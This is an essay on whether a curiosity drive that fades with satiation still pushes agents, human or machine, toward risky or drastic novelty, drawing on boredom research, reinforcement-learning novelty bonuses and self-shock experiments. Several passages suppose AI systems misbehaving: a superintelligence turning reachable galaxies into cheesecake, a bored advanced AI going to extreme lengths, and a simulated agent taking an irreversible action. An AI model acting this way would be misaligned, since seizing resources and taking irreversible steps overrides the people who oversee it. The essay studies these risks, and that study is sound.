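# Whether a curiosity drive that can be satisfied still pushes agents toward drastic novelty

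## What a satiable curiosity drive is and what is hoped from it

A curiosity drive is a motive to explore things for their own sake rather than for food, money or safety. People and many other animals have one, and engineers have built rough counterparts into computer programs that learn by trial and error. The drive is satiable if it, or the reward it gives, weakens as the agent (the person, animal or program choosing what to do) gets what it was curious about or grows used to it. This weakening, called satiation, seems to limit exploration naturally, since an agent that has lost interest has no reason to keep investigating, but it may also push the agent toward something newer and more dangerous.

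A German aquarium that had closed for the winter began to suffer blackouts that its electricians could not explain, so the staff took turns sleeping on the floor to find the cause. On the third night they saw Otto, an octopus, climb to the rim of his tank and squirt water at the 2,000-watt lamp above it. According to Aquatic Community's *Octopus turns of irritating aquarium lighting by short-circuiting a lamp*, the short circuit cut the power to the whole building, which stopped the water pumps and endangered the other animals. University of Texas' *Playful Octopuses* reports that Otto also rearranged the contents of his tank and damaged its glass by throwing rocks. The staff blamed boredom, but the lamp may simply have annoyed him. The anecdote cannot settle which it was, but it raises the question of whether an octopus with nothing new left in its tank will go to sleep, shuffle the same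 stones again, or reach for the lamp.

### Boredom, satiation and their relatives

State boredom, one of two things psychologists mean by "boredom", is a passing experience. *The Unengaged Mind*, a paper that tried to reconcile the competing theories, defines it as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity." According to the paper, a bored person cannot focus on what a satisfying activity would require, notices this, and blames the surroundings.

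*On the Function of Boredom* (Bench and Lench, 2013) uses the wanting in that definition to separate boredom from apathy. Bored and apathetic people are both dissatisfied, but only bored people are still looking for something better. A bored agent would therefore keep looking, while an agent that sits quietly is apathetic or content.

Boredom proneness is a person's lasting tendency to become bored. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, with statements such as "I often find myself at loose ends, not knowing what to do" (quoted in Bieleke, Ripper and colleagues, 2022, *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?*). Elpidorou (2014), in *The bright side of boredom*, adds that boredom-prone people are actually bored often and in many situations, not merely susceptible to boredom. They also feel dull situations more intensely, according to the review *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders*. Bench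 and Lench warn that the trait may still be quite different in kind from the temporary state of being bored. So if boredom-prone people gamble more than others, that would not show that temporary boredom makes people gamble.

Satiation can similarly be divided into local and global. Local satiation is loss of interest in one state or stimulus while interest in others remains. Global satiation is the point at which the whole drive is spent and the agent wants nothing more from it. Some cases fall between the two. A person who feels they completely understand a topic may lose interest in many questions at once, yet remain curious about other topics. Almost everyone has experienced local satiation, but it is far less clear whether any curious creature reaches global satiation. The two are easy to confuse because the same word covers both.

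Two more terms describe what can happen after interest has faded. Recovery is the return of interest in something after time away from it, as when an old record sounds good again after a year on the shelf. Escalation is a move to options more intense, risky or extreme than those the agent has tried. A bored person who goes back to the old record or picks a different one of the same sort has not escalated.

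Last, an irreversible action is one after which the agent can no longer return to some earlier states. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes a 2026 MIT project that left AI agents on a simulated island without a task, where they invented games, built temples and drew mandalas. One agent was testing how far it could throw a golden ring, got carried away, and threw it into the ocean. It then built a heart out of stones as a memorial. The throw was irreversible within the game, since the ring came back only when the game restarted, according to *Дослідники виявили, що коли в ШІ агентів немає нагальної роботи* (Сизов, 2026).

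### How a machine can be curious

Most artificial curiosity is used in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its choices to collect as much reward as it can. It has to find the best actions by trial, so it must divide its time between actions that have brought high rewards so far and actions it has hardly tried.

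The task reward is the reward the designer sets for doing the job, such as scoring points in a video game or delivering a parcel. A novelty bonus is a separate reward for reaching unfamiliar or poorly predicted states. Designers either add the bonus to the task reward or use it instead, as Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) explain in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, their survey of human and machine curiosity. In many designs the bonus for a state shrinks as the agent returns to it, because the designer wants only enough visits to estimate the state's value reliably. This shrinking is a numerical form of local satiation. Recovery also has a counterpart in Dyna-Q+, an early system whose bonus for a state grows with the time since the agent's last visit.

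The discount factor, written γ, settles how much the agent cares about later rewards. It is a number below 1, and the agent multiplies a reward by it once for each step of delay, so the total it tries to maximise is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and so on. With γ at 0.9, ten steps of delay reduce a reward to about 35 per cent of its value; with γ at 0.99 it keeps about 90 per cent. A curious agent with a low discount factor will therefore pick at whatever novelty lies close by. One with a high discount factor may cross a long dull stretch to reach something new on the far side.

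The program can do all this arithmetic without feeling anything. The philosopher Elpidorou holds that boredom is just a function, an alarm together with a push to do something else, so a machine that performed this function would be bored. Readers who doubt that can take a "bored" machine to mean one that behaves as this program does once the bonus has dwindled.

### Questions that end, and a wish for anything at all

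Much of this subject rests on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's distinction between specific and diversive exploration, described in *Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish version of a 1966 article. In specific exploration, an animal is uneasy because it lacks a particular piece of information, and it turns to sources that can supply it. In diversive exploration, the animal has too little going on around it and looks for stimulation from any source, with almost any content, as long as it offers about the right amount of novelty, surprise, complexity or change. Berlyne used the word "curiosity" only for the unease behind specific exploration and thought diversive exploration had quite different motives. Later writers have spoken of "diversive curiosity", though Ady and colleagues note that some dispute whether it is curiosity at all.

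Specific curiosity can end once its question is answered. Ady and colleagues illustrate this with a Father Brown story by G. K. Chesterton. The reader learns of a splash of dark fluid on a white-papered wall and wonders how it got there. A page later, a waiter explains that two clergymen threw soup at the wall, and the reader has no urge to read the answer again. Ady and colleagues call this "cessation when satisfied" and list it among the five properties that define specific curiosity. They concede that researchers have done surprisingly little to confirm it by experiment.

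The end of the book is less reassuring, because each question ends when it should but the reading continues. In the running example, the reader finishes the book and goes straight back to the shop for a different one, since buying the same book again would be pointless. The more the reader reads, the more they like reading. People also deliberately make themselves curious by picking up puzzles and mysteries they could have left alone.

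No answer can end diversive curiosity, but it can be satisfied for a while. Berlyne describes the animal as seeking an optimum of stimulation rather than ever more of it, and he adds that the optimum varies with personality, culture and recent experience. The satisfaction lasts while the surroundings remain stimulating enough, and the curiosity returns as they grow familiar. An agent with only specific curiosity might therefore halt when it runs out of questions. If it also has diversive curiosity, running out of questions is more or less what makes it start looking again.

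### The hope and the worry

People usually fear that a very curious agent will keep taking more time, material and risk, because there is always more to learn. A satiable drive seems to avoid this. Suppose the agent's surroundings hold 1,000 things and it loses interest in each after 20 looks. After 20,000 looks, its curiosity is satisfied and it leaves the world alone. Nobody has to monitor it or switch it off, because the limit is built into the drive, and a cleverer agent would only reach that limit sooner. This picture is attractive, and a good deal of ordinary experience supports it, such as children abandoning their toys.

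However, the sum depends on three conditions. The list of things must not grow while the agent works through it, which is hard to satisfy if the agent can build new things or if each answer raises further questions. Interest must not recover once it has faded, and the agent must have no other motive that keeps it busy after its curiosity is gone.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate that last condition with a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, until further improvements became negligible. Then it would stop exploring and turn all the other galaxies it could reach into the best cheesecake it had found. Its exploration would end, as the hope predicts, but the world would be no better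 off, because its appetite for cheesecake has no such limit. So the hope is strongest for an agent whose only open-ended motive is curiosity, or whose other wants are also bounded.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a superintelligence would have a curiosity drive. It could estimate how useful a piece of information would be and decide whether to pursue it, without any feeling for novelty. If they are right, the dispute about satiation concerns only people, animals and machines that have such a drive.

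This hope is often confused with a different one about curious machines. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes Elon Musk suggesting that an AI built to understand the universe would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence. His hope depends on the AI staying interested in people. An AI that tired of familiar things could tire of people too, so Musk's hope becomes less plausible the more effectively satiation works.

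The worry is that this same fading could push an agent toward drastic actions. Suppose an agent values a familiar game at 10 and a risky, untried climb at 4. It plays the game first, but once the game goes stale and its value drops to 3, the agent chooses the climb, even though the climb is no more attractive than before. Worse, an agent that always takes the best available option will use up the safe and pleasant ones first, so the options still untried later will tend to be those it earlier had reason to avoid. Some of these may be irreversible, and because the agent can't grow tired of an irreversible action by repeating it beforehand, the action stays novel until the agent takes it.

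Bench and Lench propose that boredom urges people toward whatever differs from their present situation, pleasant or not. Their example is a violent river so dangerous that nobody has crossed it, and nobody knows what is on the other side. Arthur Schopenhauer had put the general idea more darkly in the nineteenth century. In a line quoted in Nautilus' *Curiosity depends on what you already know*, he describes boredom as a bird of prey that hovers over us, ready to drop on any life that is "secure from need", which means the trouble begins once needs are satisfied.

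Elpidorou extends the worry to machines in Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*. He argues that an advanced AI that keeps learning would need more and more to engage it, that its opportunities might not keep up, and that confining it would make the problem worse. A participant in the online discussion *Curiosity as a solution to AGI alignment* likewise expects a curious AI to go to "fairly extreme limits" to satiate itself, sacrificing other values in the process.

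The argument for this worry has gaps. In the example of the climb, the agent's choice depends on the value of resting. If that value is 5, the agent rests and never climbs. State boredom is unpleasant, so it lowers the value of rest for a person, perhaps below that of a poor and risky option. A machine whose novelty bonus has fallen to zero incurs no such penalty unless the designer adds one. Ady and colleagues also point out that a program can collect its bonus only for a state it has already reached, so the bonus alone does not direct the program to states it has never seen. Finally, an agent that seeks something different does not necessarily seek something more extreme. Bench and Lench themselves suggest that someone who has just been speeding through traffic may next want something calm, such as a lecture.

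Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether the drive ever stops with where the agent goes when it moves on. An octopus that shuffled the same stones all its life would have a drive that never stopped, but it would trouble nobody. Another octopus might short out a lamp during its first winter and then lose interest in everything for good, so it would have caused damage even though its drive stopped.

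## Boredom as a signal to switch activities

Several psychologists and philosophers think boredom is useful because it gets people to drop one activity and take up another. Researchers call these theories functional because they explain boredom by what it does rather than how it feels. The theories are relevant to satiable curiosity because they describe what happens just after interest fades.

Bench and Lench propose that boredom prompts people to find a new goal when their feelings about the current one fade. People are happy when they reach a goal, angry when something blocks it and sad when they lose it. Each of these feelings weakens with time, so the person has less to gain from carrying on, and boredom sets in as the feeling approaches neutral. In their example, a couple on honeymoon eventually tire of lounging around with only one person to talk to, and they go back to work. Bench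 and Lench argue that if emotions never faded, nobody would have a motive to take up anything new. Their proposal still needs experimental testing. If it is right, local satiation starts the next pursuit, so it is unlikely to end all pursuit.

In *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, Elpidorou treats boredom as an alarm and explains what triggers it. He argues that people want "satisfactory cognitive engagement", which requires that they can pay attention to what they are doing and that they find the mental effort acceptable. Boredom arises when they want this and either condition fails. The unpleasant feeling, wandering attention and wish to be elsewhere then push them to become engaged again, which ends the boredom. Repetition alone does not cause boredom, because religious rituals and comedy routines can gain meaning from being repetitive.

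In *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018), Westgate and Wilson name two causes of boredom, either of which is enough. The first is trouble paying attention, which happens when a task demands more or less than the person's mental resources, so both tasks that are too hard and tasks that are too easy can be boring. The second is a lack of meaning, which happens when the task serves no goal the person values. Across 14 studies with 1,364 participants, trouble concentrating and lack of meaning each predicted boredom separately. When an experiment gave a dull task more meaning by having it earn money for charity, people found it less boring.

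In this model, switching activities is only one of four ways a bored person can relieve boredom. The person can also make the task harder or easier, increase their capacity for it (through sleep, coffee or practice), or find a reason to care about it. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described a factory worker who stayed interested in a monotonous assembly-line job by trying to beat his own best times.

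### Comparing the task with the alternatives

Boredom also depends on what else a person could be doing. Kurzban, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, start from the fact that people can use some mental processes for only a few things at once. Each task therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever the person gives up by doing it. In their theory, the mind tracks this cost and produces an unpleasant feeling in proportion to it, such as effort, fatigue or boredom. The feeling influences what the person does next, but other considerations can outweigh it, which is why people stay in boring jobs for the salary.

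Suppose a task yields 2 units of value a minute at first and loses 0.1 each minute as it grows familiar. After t minutes it yields 2 − 0.1t. If the person thinks the alternatives would yield a units a minute, boredom sets in when the two are equal:

2 − 0.1t = a, so t = (2 − a) / 0.1

A person who believes the alternatives are worth 1.2 is bored after 8 minutes, while one who believes they are worth 0.3 is bored after 17. The task and the speed of satiation are the same in both cases. Someone who has heard of something next door worth 1.9 will be bored after one minute.

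The person's belief about the alternatives may also be wrong. If they expect 1.2 units a minute elsewhere but the alternatives yield only 0.3, they leave nine minutes too early. In those nine minutes, the task would have yielded 6.75 units, while the alternatives yield 2.7. The earlier example of an agent that tires of each thing after 20 looks doesn't account for the effect of such beliefs. A curious agent might give up on a subject after five looks or fifty, depending on what it thinks it is missing.

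*The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Geana and colleagues in which participants repeatedly chose between two options with uncertain payoffs, knowing what task would come next. Those expecting a more interesting task found the present one more boring, even though they could not switch early. However, three other experiments gave the theory less support. Offering more money for an alternative task did not change how people rated the task they were doing. Making the alternative more enjoyable did change the ratings, including those for boredom, but did not change how fast or accurately people worked.

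Boredom also depends on what people believe about their current task. In a study reported in *Boredom* (Danckert, Mugon and colleagues, 2018), people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer that chose each move equally often, so no strategy could win more than a third of the rounds. The experimenters told one group the truth and falsely told the other that the computer had a weakness they could exploit. The second group was less bored.

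### Two formal models

In *Boredom and Flow*, Chater, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2019) treat boredom as a way of directing attention, which is flexible but scarce. They pair boredom with flow, the state of being so absorbed in a task that one notices nothing else. They call their theory "counterfactual" because it concerns what else attention could be used for.

Agrawal and colleagues express the comparison in the language of reinforcement learning. They give each action a total value:

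total value = Q + VOI

Q is the reward the agent expects from an action, given what it knows now. VOI, the value of information, is the extra reward it can expect later because the action teaches it to choose better. VOI is gain (how much a discovery would improve the agent's choices) multiplied by need (how often the agent will be able to use the improvement, with later uses discounted). A task the agent has mastered has no VOI left. The agent is bored when its current task has a lower total value (Q plus VOI) than something else it could do.

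Their example works like a choice between two slot machines. The first always pays 1. The second starts at 0, and its payout moves up or down by 1 each round with equal chance, whether or not anyone plays it. Its expected payout stays at 0, so an agent that cared only about expected reward would never play it. But the longer the agent ignores it, the less the agent knows about its current payout. The chance that it pays 2 or more is 25 per cent after two rounds and about 40 per cent after sixteen.

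An agent that tries the second machine loses 1 unit on average, because it gives up a sure 1 for an expected 0. If the second machine gives more, the agent stays with it, and otherwise it goes back. When the second machine has gone untried for two rounds, being able to make this choice gains the agent an average of 0.25 units in each later round, so it needs four later rounds to make up the loss. After sixteen untried rounds, the gain is about 1.17 units a round, and one later round is enough. This also explains a finding that people explore more in longer games, where they have more chances to use what they learn.

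The first machine never gets worse in this example. The agent becomes restless only because the rest of its world keeps changing unobserved. An agent in such a world would never reach global satiation, because its knowledge of whatever it wasn't observing would keep going out of date. If the world didn't change, the agent could learn the second machine's payout once and have no reason to check again.

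The exploration here is also quite mild. The agent briefly tries the neglected machine and usually returns to the old one, which is closer to rotating between options than to seeking ever greater novelty. But this works only because the agent can always return. If playing the second machine could break the first, a trial that went badly would lose the agent far more than one round's reward.

Agrawal and colleagues also separate boredom from fatigue. They think fatigue reflects the value of stopping to process what an agent already knows, while boredom reflects the value of learning something new. Rest therefore helps a tired agent but may leave it bored.

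### An urge to leave without a destination

All these theories explain why a bored person wants to stop an activity, but most do not explain what the person will do next. Elpidorou calls the desire in boredom "thin" because it amounts to the command "Do something else!" without indicating what. He thinks this explains why researchers have linked boredom to both helpful and harmful behaviour, and why bored people so often don't know what to do. The arithmetic above represents the alternatives only by the number 1.2, so boredom would set in after 8 minutes whether the alternative was taking a walk, making a phone call or stealing a car.

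Danckert and colleagues compare boredom to pain. Someone who hits their thumb with a hammer knows at once that something is wrong but still has to decide whether to fetch ice. Similarly, the researchers write, "boredom's job ends with the signaling of a problem". They add that leaving the task may be the wrong response, since a bored person might do better to find a way to engage with it.

Their account is somewhat inconsistent. They say boredom signals that opportunity costs have passed some threshold, but they also deny that an activity becomes boring by comparing badly with another. In Geana's experiment, people who expected an interesting task were more bored, which suggests that alternatives do matter. Perhaps people have only a rough sense of how much else is available and do not compare the task with particular activities. That would fit both the experiment and the familiar experience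 of wanting to do something else without knowing what.

This supports only half of the worry about satiable curiosity. An agent with something like human boredom will probably switch activities when its interest fades, but what it switches to depends on which options it can think of, how easily it can reach them and how it values their risks.

### Theories that give the urge a direction

In the 1950s and 1960s, Donald Hebb and Berlyne held a more specific theory, called optimal arousal. They thought people feel uncomfortable when their arousal is above or below a preferred level, much as in Berlyne's account of diversive exploration. Arousal is the body's level of alertness, which researchers measure through heart rate, sweating or self-reports. If the theory is right, boredom pushes people toward more intense experiences, but the push ends at the preferred level unless that level rises.

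The evidence suggests that people are less aroused when bored. *A systematic review and multilevel meta-analysis* (Stempfer, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies with 6,570 participants. In correlational studies, more boredom went with slightly less arousal, with a correlation of −0.13. In experiments, bored people were on average 0.40 standard deviations less aroused than comparison groups. These results don't favour Berlyne's view that arousal rises as a bored person grows restless, or Bench and Lench's expectation that a bored person's body prepares for action.

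Many of those comparison groups, however, were angry, anxious or excited. Bored people's arousal differed by only 0.03 standard deviations from that of people who were waiting or doing nothing, which is indistinguishable from no difference. So boredom is not clearly more or less arousing than idleness, though sitting idle in a laboratory may itself make people drowsy. The pooled figures also reflect arousal at single moments, so they could miss a rise late in a boring session. In one study that Danckert and colleagues describe, people who read a text about the properties of soil became both sleepier and more restless.

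The meta-analysis therefore counts against defining boredom by high arousal. It does not test whether bored people seek stimulation, and a drowsy person could still want it.

Boredom has a more constructive role in other theories. In Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow, people are bored when their skills exceed the challenge, so a harder task relieves the boredom. Another experiment by Geana and colleagues fits this fairly well. Participants had to guess the next number in a series. In one version, the numbers clustered around an average that people could learn. In a second, the numbers were random, and in a third, the experimenters revealed each number beforehand. People became more bored as they had less to learn. When they could choose between the versions, they spent the most time on the learnable one, although the third paid better.

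This limits the idea that bored people want novelty of any sort. Every number in the random series was unpredictable, but people preferred the series they learned something from. *Same Same but Different What is Boredom Actually* similarly proposes that boredom begins once a person's errors in predicting rewards have become as small as possible, and that its function is to drive exploration. An agent that worked this way would be drawn to things it could come to understand, which might be safe or dangerous.

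Westgate and Wilson's theory also implies that boredom can lead people away from novelty. Someone bored by an easy task has mental capacity to spare and should look for something novel or complex, but someone bored by a task that is too hard should prefer to switch to something simple and familiar, such as an undemanding phone game.

Wijnand van Tilburg and Eric Igou think that boredom is a response to a lack of meaning and that bored people try to get meaning back. People can find meaning in charity, friendship and good work, but also in hostility. Bench and Lench describe experiments in which bored participants turned to nostalgia, and others in which they favoured their own group and treated outsiders more harshly.

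It is also doubtful that bored people are always looking for meaning. Danckert and colleagues point out that a tired person can watch hours of reality television without being bored, even if they don't find it meaningful. They suggest that boredom often makes an activity seem meaningless, rather than meaninglessness making it boring. The charity experiments show that a lack of meaning can cause boredom, but they don't show that every bored person wants meaning, and some may just want a thrill.

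Creativity is perhaps the most commonly cited benefit of boredom, but the evidence is thin. Danckert and colleagues found only three studies that tested the link directly. In the first, students who were more bored wrote worse essays. The second combined boredom with elation in its analysis, so boredom may have contributed nothing. In the third, people copied or read out numbers from a telephone book and then thought of unusual uses for an everyday object. Those who said they had daydreamed did better than people who had skipped the telephone book, but daydreaming may have relieved their boredom, or they may have been more creative to begin with.

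### Bored people who start nothing

Some bored people neither settle into an activity nor switch to another. Danckert and colleagues suggest that boredom-prone people may suffer from a "failure to launch", in which they want something to do but cannot commit to any option. They may think about the choice endlessly, find every option equally dull or fear failing at whatever they pick. Danckert and colleagues compare them to a bored child who demands suggestions from a parent and then rejects them all.

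They call the idea speculative, but they have some evidence for it. Over seven university terms, they gave questionnaires to groups of 927 to 2,660 students. Students who liked to get on with things were less prone to boredom (correlations of −0.27 to −0.39), while those who liked to weigh their options carefully were somewhat more prone to it (0.21 to 0.28). These correlations are modest and do not show whether boredom is a cause or an effect. People may be bored because they cannot decide, or they may deliberate so much because nothing appeals to them.

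The switching example assumed that someone who expects 1.2 elsewhere can find an activity that provides it. A person who fails to launch into a new activity may have the same general belief but judge each specific suggestion to be worth only 0.3. They are bored after 8 minutes and are still sitting there bored after 17.

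## What bored people choose in laboratory experiments

Outside a laboratory, bored people have so many options that researchers can rarely tell why they chose one. Experimenters therefore give people a dull film or an empty room and only a few things to do. Usually one option is unpleasant or harmful, such as pressing a button that gives them an electric shock. If boredom makes people more willing to press it, that supports the worry that satiable curiosity can still push agents toward drastic novelty. But whether people press the button also depends on what else they could do.

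### Alone with a shock button

The best-known of these experiments comes from *Just think* (2014), in which the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues report 11 studies of people alone with their thoughts. In the tenth, 55 students first tried several sensations, including a mild electric shock. They said how much of an imaginary five dollars they would pay to feel each one again or to avoid it. Each student then spent 15 minutes alone trying to enjoy their own thoughts, and could press a button to repeat the shock.

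*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports that 25 students gave themselves shocks. Most took one or two, but one took 119 and another 190. Wilson's team was most interested in the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid another shock. According to Science News' *People will take pain over being left alone with their thoughts*, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women in this group still shocked themselves. The team's paper, *Just think*, concludes that most people would rather do something than nothing, "even if that something is negative."

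In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) drew the opposite conclusion from the same 42 students' data. They pointed out that 57 per cent took no shocks and only 17 per cent took more than two. A shock lasts a second or two, so nearly everyone spent nearly all of the 15 minutes thinking. The shock was also fairly mild. Even the students who would pay to avoid it rated it an average of 4.12 on a nine-point pleasantness scale, where 5 was neutral.

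In their written reasons, 14 of the 18 students who shocked themselves mentioned some curiosity about the shock or its effects, and only four mentioned boredom. Twelve of the 18 said they had been thinking about pleasant things such as friends and beach holidays, so the students did not seem desperate to escape their thoughts.

Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that curiosity was an odd explanation, because the students had already felt the shock and said they would pay to avoid it. One student wanted to see whether it would hurt as much the second time, but Wilson and his co-authors doubted that anyone enjoying their thoughts would bother to find out. They added that people often misjudge their own reasons.

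Students who shocked themselves rated the 15 minutes about as boring and as enjoyable as the other students did. Wilson and colleagues point out that these ratings covered the whole period, so the shocks may have relieved boredom that would otherwise have shown up. The ratings therefore can't show that boredom made students press the button. The study also had no comparison group with both a shock button and something interesting to do, so it shows that many people will shock themselves in an empty room, but not whether they do so because they are bored.

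### Curiosity about the shock itself

Eder and colleagues tested Wilson's explanation by offering a choice of shocks. If people press a button to escape the effort of entertaining themselves, they should choose the mildest shock. Thrill-seekers should choose the strongest, and people drawn to uncertainty should choose one of unpredictable strength. The researchers set the current 30 per cent above the level each person called slightly painful, so it almost certainly hurt.

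In the first experiment, 70 people spent 15 minutes alone with four buttons. One gave the familiar shock, one a weaker shock, one a shock with twice as many pulses, and one a shock of random strength. Sixty-two people shocked themselves, and most people tried every kind.

In the second experiment, 59 other people tried each button once before the 15 minutes began, and 47 of them went on to shock themselves. Eder and colleagues think the trial had partly satisfied people's curiosity. They report that a drop this large, from 89 to 80 per cent, would occur by chance less than 3 per cent of the time. But their figure matches a test that treats the 89 per cent as exact, and that percentage also came from a small sample. A standard comparison of 62 out of 70 with 47 out of 59 gives about 8 per cent, which is weak evidence. The median number of shocks also rose from 10 to 22, which is hard to explain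 if the trial had satisfied people's curiosity.

The third experiment replaced the random button with one that did nothing. Thirty of the 34 people still shocked themselves. The table gives the median number of times people pressed each button.

| Button | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | not offered | not offered | 6.5 |
| Weaker shock | 3 | 5 | 13.5 |
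| Familiar shock | 3 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Stronger shock | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Random shock | 2 | 5 | not offered |

People tried a mix of the options, which looks more like exploration than thrill-seeking or distraction. Most of them were probably not seeking a thrill, because people never favoured the stronger shock. If they had only wanted a distraction from thinking, they should have chosen the mildest option every time, but they did not.

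The timing of the presses suggests that boredom was not the main cause. In the third experiment, people waited 47 seconds on average before their first press. They pressed most in the first few minutes and less and less after that. If boredom were the main cause, they should have pressed more as the session went on.

Presses of all four buttons declined together, so on average people lost interest in the shocks without escalating. If they had moved on to stronger shocks as they tired of weak ones, presses of the stronger button would have risen while presses of the weaker one fell. Some individuals may have differed from the average, and this analysis left out two people with extreme numbers of presses. In the second experiment, one person pressed the buttons 605 times, or about once every second and a half. Eder and colleagues suggest that such people were testing how much they could endure.

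In the fourth experiment, 91 people either listed pleasant thoughts, listed unpleasant ones or answered trivia questions before a six-minute wait. The screen then reminded the first two groups of their lists to make thinking easier. Fifty-four people (59 per cent) shocked themselves, with no significant difference between the groups.

None of these experiments deliberately made people bored, and participants were only moderately bored, with average ratings of 4 to 5 on a nine-point scale. More bored participants took more shocks in the first experiment (a correlation of 0.31), but there was no reliable link in the other three. The results are therefore better evidence about curiosity than about boredom.

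Curiosity can be strong enough to make people risk pain. Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, tested this with prank pens that give an electric shock when clicked. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, 54 students could click the pens to pass the time while they waited for what they thought was the real study. Some students saw five red pens that would shock them and five green pens that would not, and they clicked about two red pens and one green pen. Other students saw ten yellow pens and knew only that some had batteries, and they clicked about five.

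In a second experiment, students saw pens of all three colours together. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016), they clicked the yellow pens, which might or might not shock them, more than the safe pens or the red pens, which were sure to shock them. So the pain itself was not the main attraction, because the red pens guaranteed it.

Clicking a pen showed the student whether that pen gave a shock, but not whether the others did. In Berlyne's terms, this is specific curiosity, and each answer satisfies it, but the student may take several shocks because there are several pens to test. The total harm depends on how many unknowns there are in the surroundings and how much it hurts to resolve each one.

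Hsee and Ruan found the same pattern with sounds. Students saw 48 buttons on a screen, each of which played the sound of either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 buttons when most were unlabelled, but about 28 when most were labelled. The more they clicked, the worse they felt afterwards. In another experiment, people could uncover hidden pictures of unpleasant insects. They uncovered fewer if they first had to predict how they would feel, so briefly thinking about the consequences may be enough to weaken this sort of curiosity.

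### Making people bored on purpose

To isolate the effect of boredom, researchers have to compare bored people with less bored people who have the same options. Havermans, Vancleef and colleagues (2015), in *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom*, did this in two experiments, each with 30 participants. Each participant attended two one-hour sessions, watching a documentary in one and a single clip from it over and over in the other. In the first experiment they could eat M&Ms as they watched, and in the second they could give themselves shocks.

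The repeated clip made people eat more chocolate and more willing to shock themselves. Havermans and colleagues conclude that bored people eat to escape monotony, not because they crave a treat. But nobody was offered chocolate and shocks at the same time. The experiments show that a bored person may take whatever is available, but not which of the two they would choose.

Boredom might also be just one of many bad moods that make people hurt themselves. *Is monotony worse than melancholy?* (Jarrett, 2016) describes how Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues at Maastricht University tested this with 69 participants. For an hour, participants watched a documentary about a memory researcher, a sad film about a girl who needed a bone marrow transplant, or a repeating 83-second clip of the memory researcher playing tennis. They could give themselves electric shocks whenever they liked and choose their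 strength.

The sad film had no more effect than the documentary. The tennis clip led people to take more shocks and raised the average intensity of their strongest shock. The difference was largest among participants who had harmed themselves in the past. In this group, those who watched the tennis clip took just over 20 shocks on average, and their strongest averaged just under 10 milliamps. Those who watched the documentary took fewer than two, with a strongest shock below 4 milliamps.

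Nederkoorn's laboratory ran a similar experiment with 146 participants and measured each person's pain threshold first. The boring film was a 36-second clip that repeated for 42 minutes, and the other groups watched either a documentary or an upsetting drama about slavery for the same length of time. The shocks participants could give themselves started at 0.5 milliamps, and they could raise or lower the strength in steps of 0.5 milliamps. Boredom increased the number of shocks only among people with a history of self-injury. But among everyone who took at least one shock, bored people reached higher strengths relative to their own pain threshold than people who watched the documentary.

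This is the closest these experiments come to showing escalation, but the evidence is weak. The differences became significant only after the researchers dealt with three extreme values. The bored group also happened to include more people with a history of self-injury. And the strength could rise by only one step at a time, so reaching the maximum of 10 milliamps took at least 20 shocks. People who pressed more often had more chances to increase the strength, so a higher peak might partly reflect more pressing rather than a growing desire for strong shocks.

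### A screaming pig and some birds

In all these experiments, a bored person could take the one thing on offer or do nothing, but daily life usually offers something better. Nederkoorn's laboratory therefore gave 129 students two buttons, one that played four seconds of birdsong and one that played four seconds of a screaming pig. The students heard both sounds beforehand, so they knew what each button would play. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the pleasantness of the birdsong at 81 and the pig at 12.

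For the next 15 minutes, the students could press either button while they typed. To induce boredom, the researchers had one group type the word "Abramson" repeatedly. A neutral group described their journey to the university, and a third group described a time they had been very angry. Bored students played the pig about five more times on average than neutral students did, even though they could have played the birds instead. Anger had no significant effect on how often students played the pig.

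But boredom increased the use of the birdsong much more, by about 13 plays. The published averages and group sizes imply these figures for each student:

| Group | Pig | Birds | Pig's share of all plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bored | 7.6 | 22.2 | 25 per cent |
| Neutral | 2.3 | 8.8 | 21 per cent |

Boredom nearly tripled the total number of plays but hardly changed how students divided them between the two sounds. The bored students seem to have wanted more of everything, including some of what they disliked. If they had developed a taste for unpleasant things, the pig sound's share of plays should have grown a lot.

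Some of the increase may not come from feeling bored. Typing one word over and over leaves a person free to think about the buttons, while describing a journey or an old quarrel takes concentration, so the neutral group may have pressed less because they were busy. That mechanism would differ from the unpleasant push that theorists describe, but it would still be relevant to agents, since an agent that has run out of interesting work also has attention to spare.

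### Choosing unpleasant pictures

Bench and Lench proposed that boredom urges people toward whatever differs from their present situation. *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) describes three experiments with pictures in which they tested this idea. In the first, 55 students saw the same neutral pictures several times, then could either see more of that kind or switch to new, unpleasant ones, such as cockroaches and dirty dishes. More than half switched, and the more bored they felt, the more likely they were to switch. How prone they were to boredom in general did not affect their choice.

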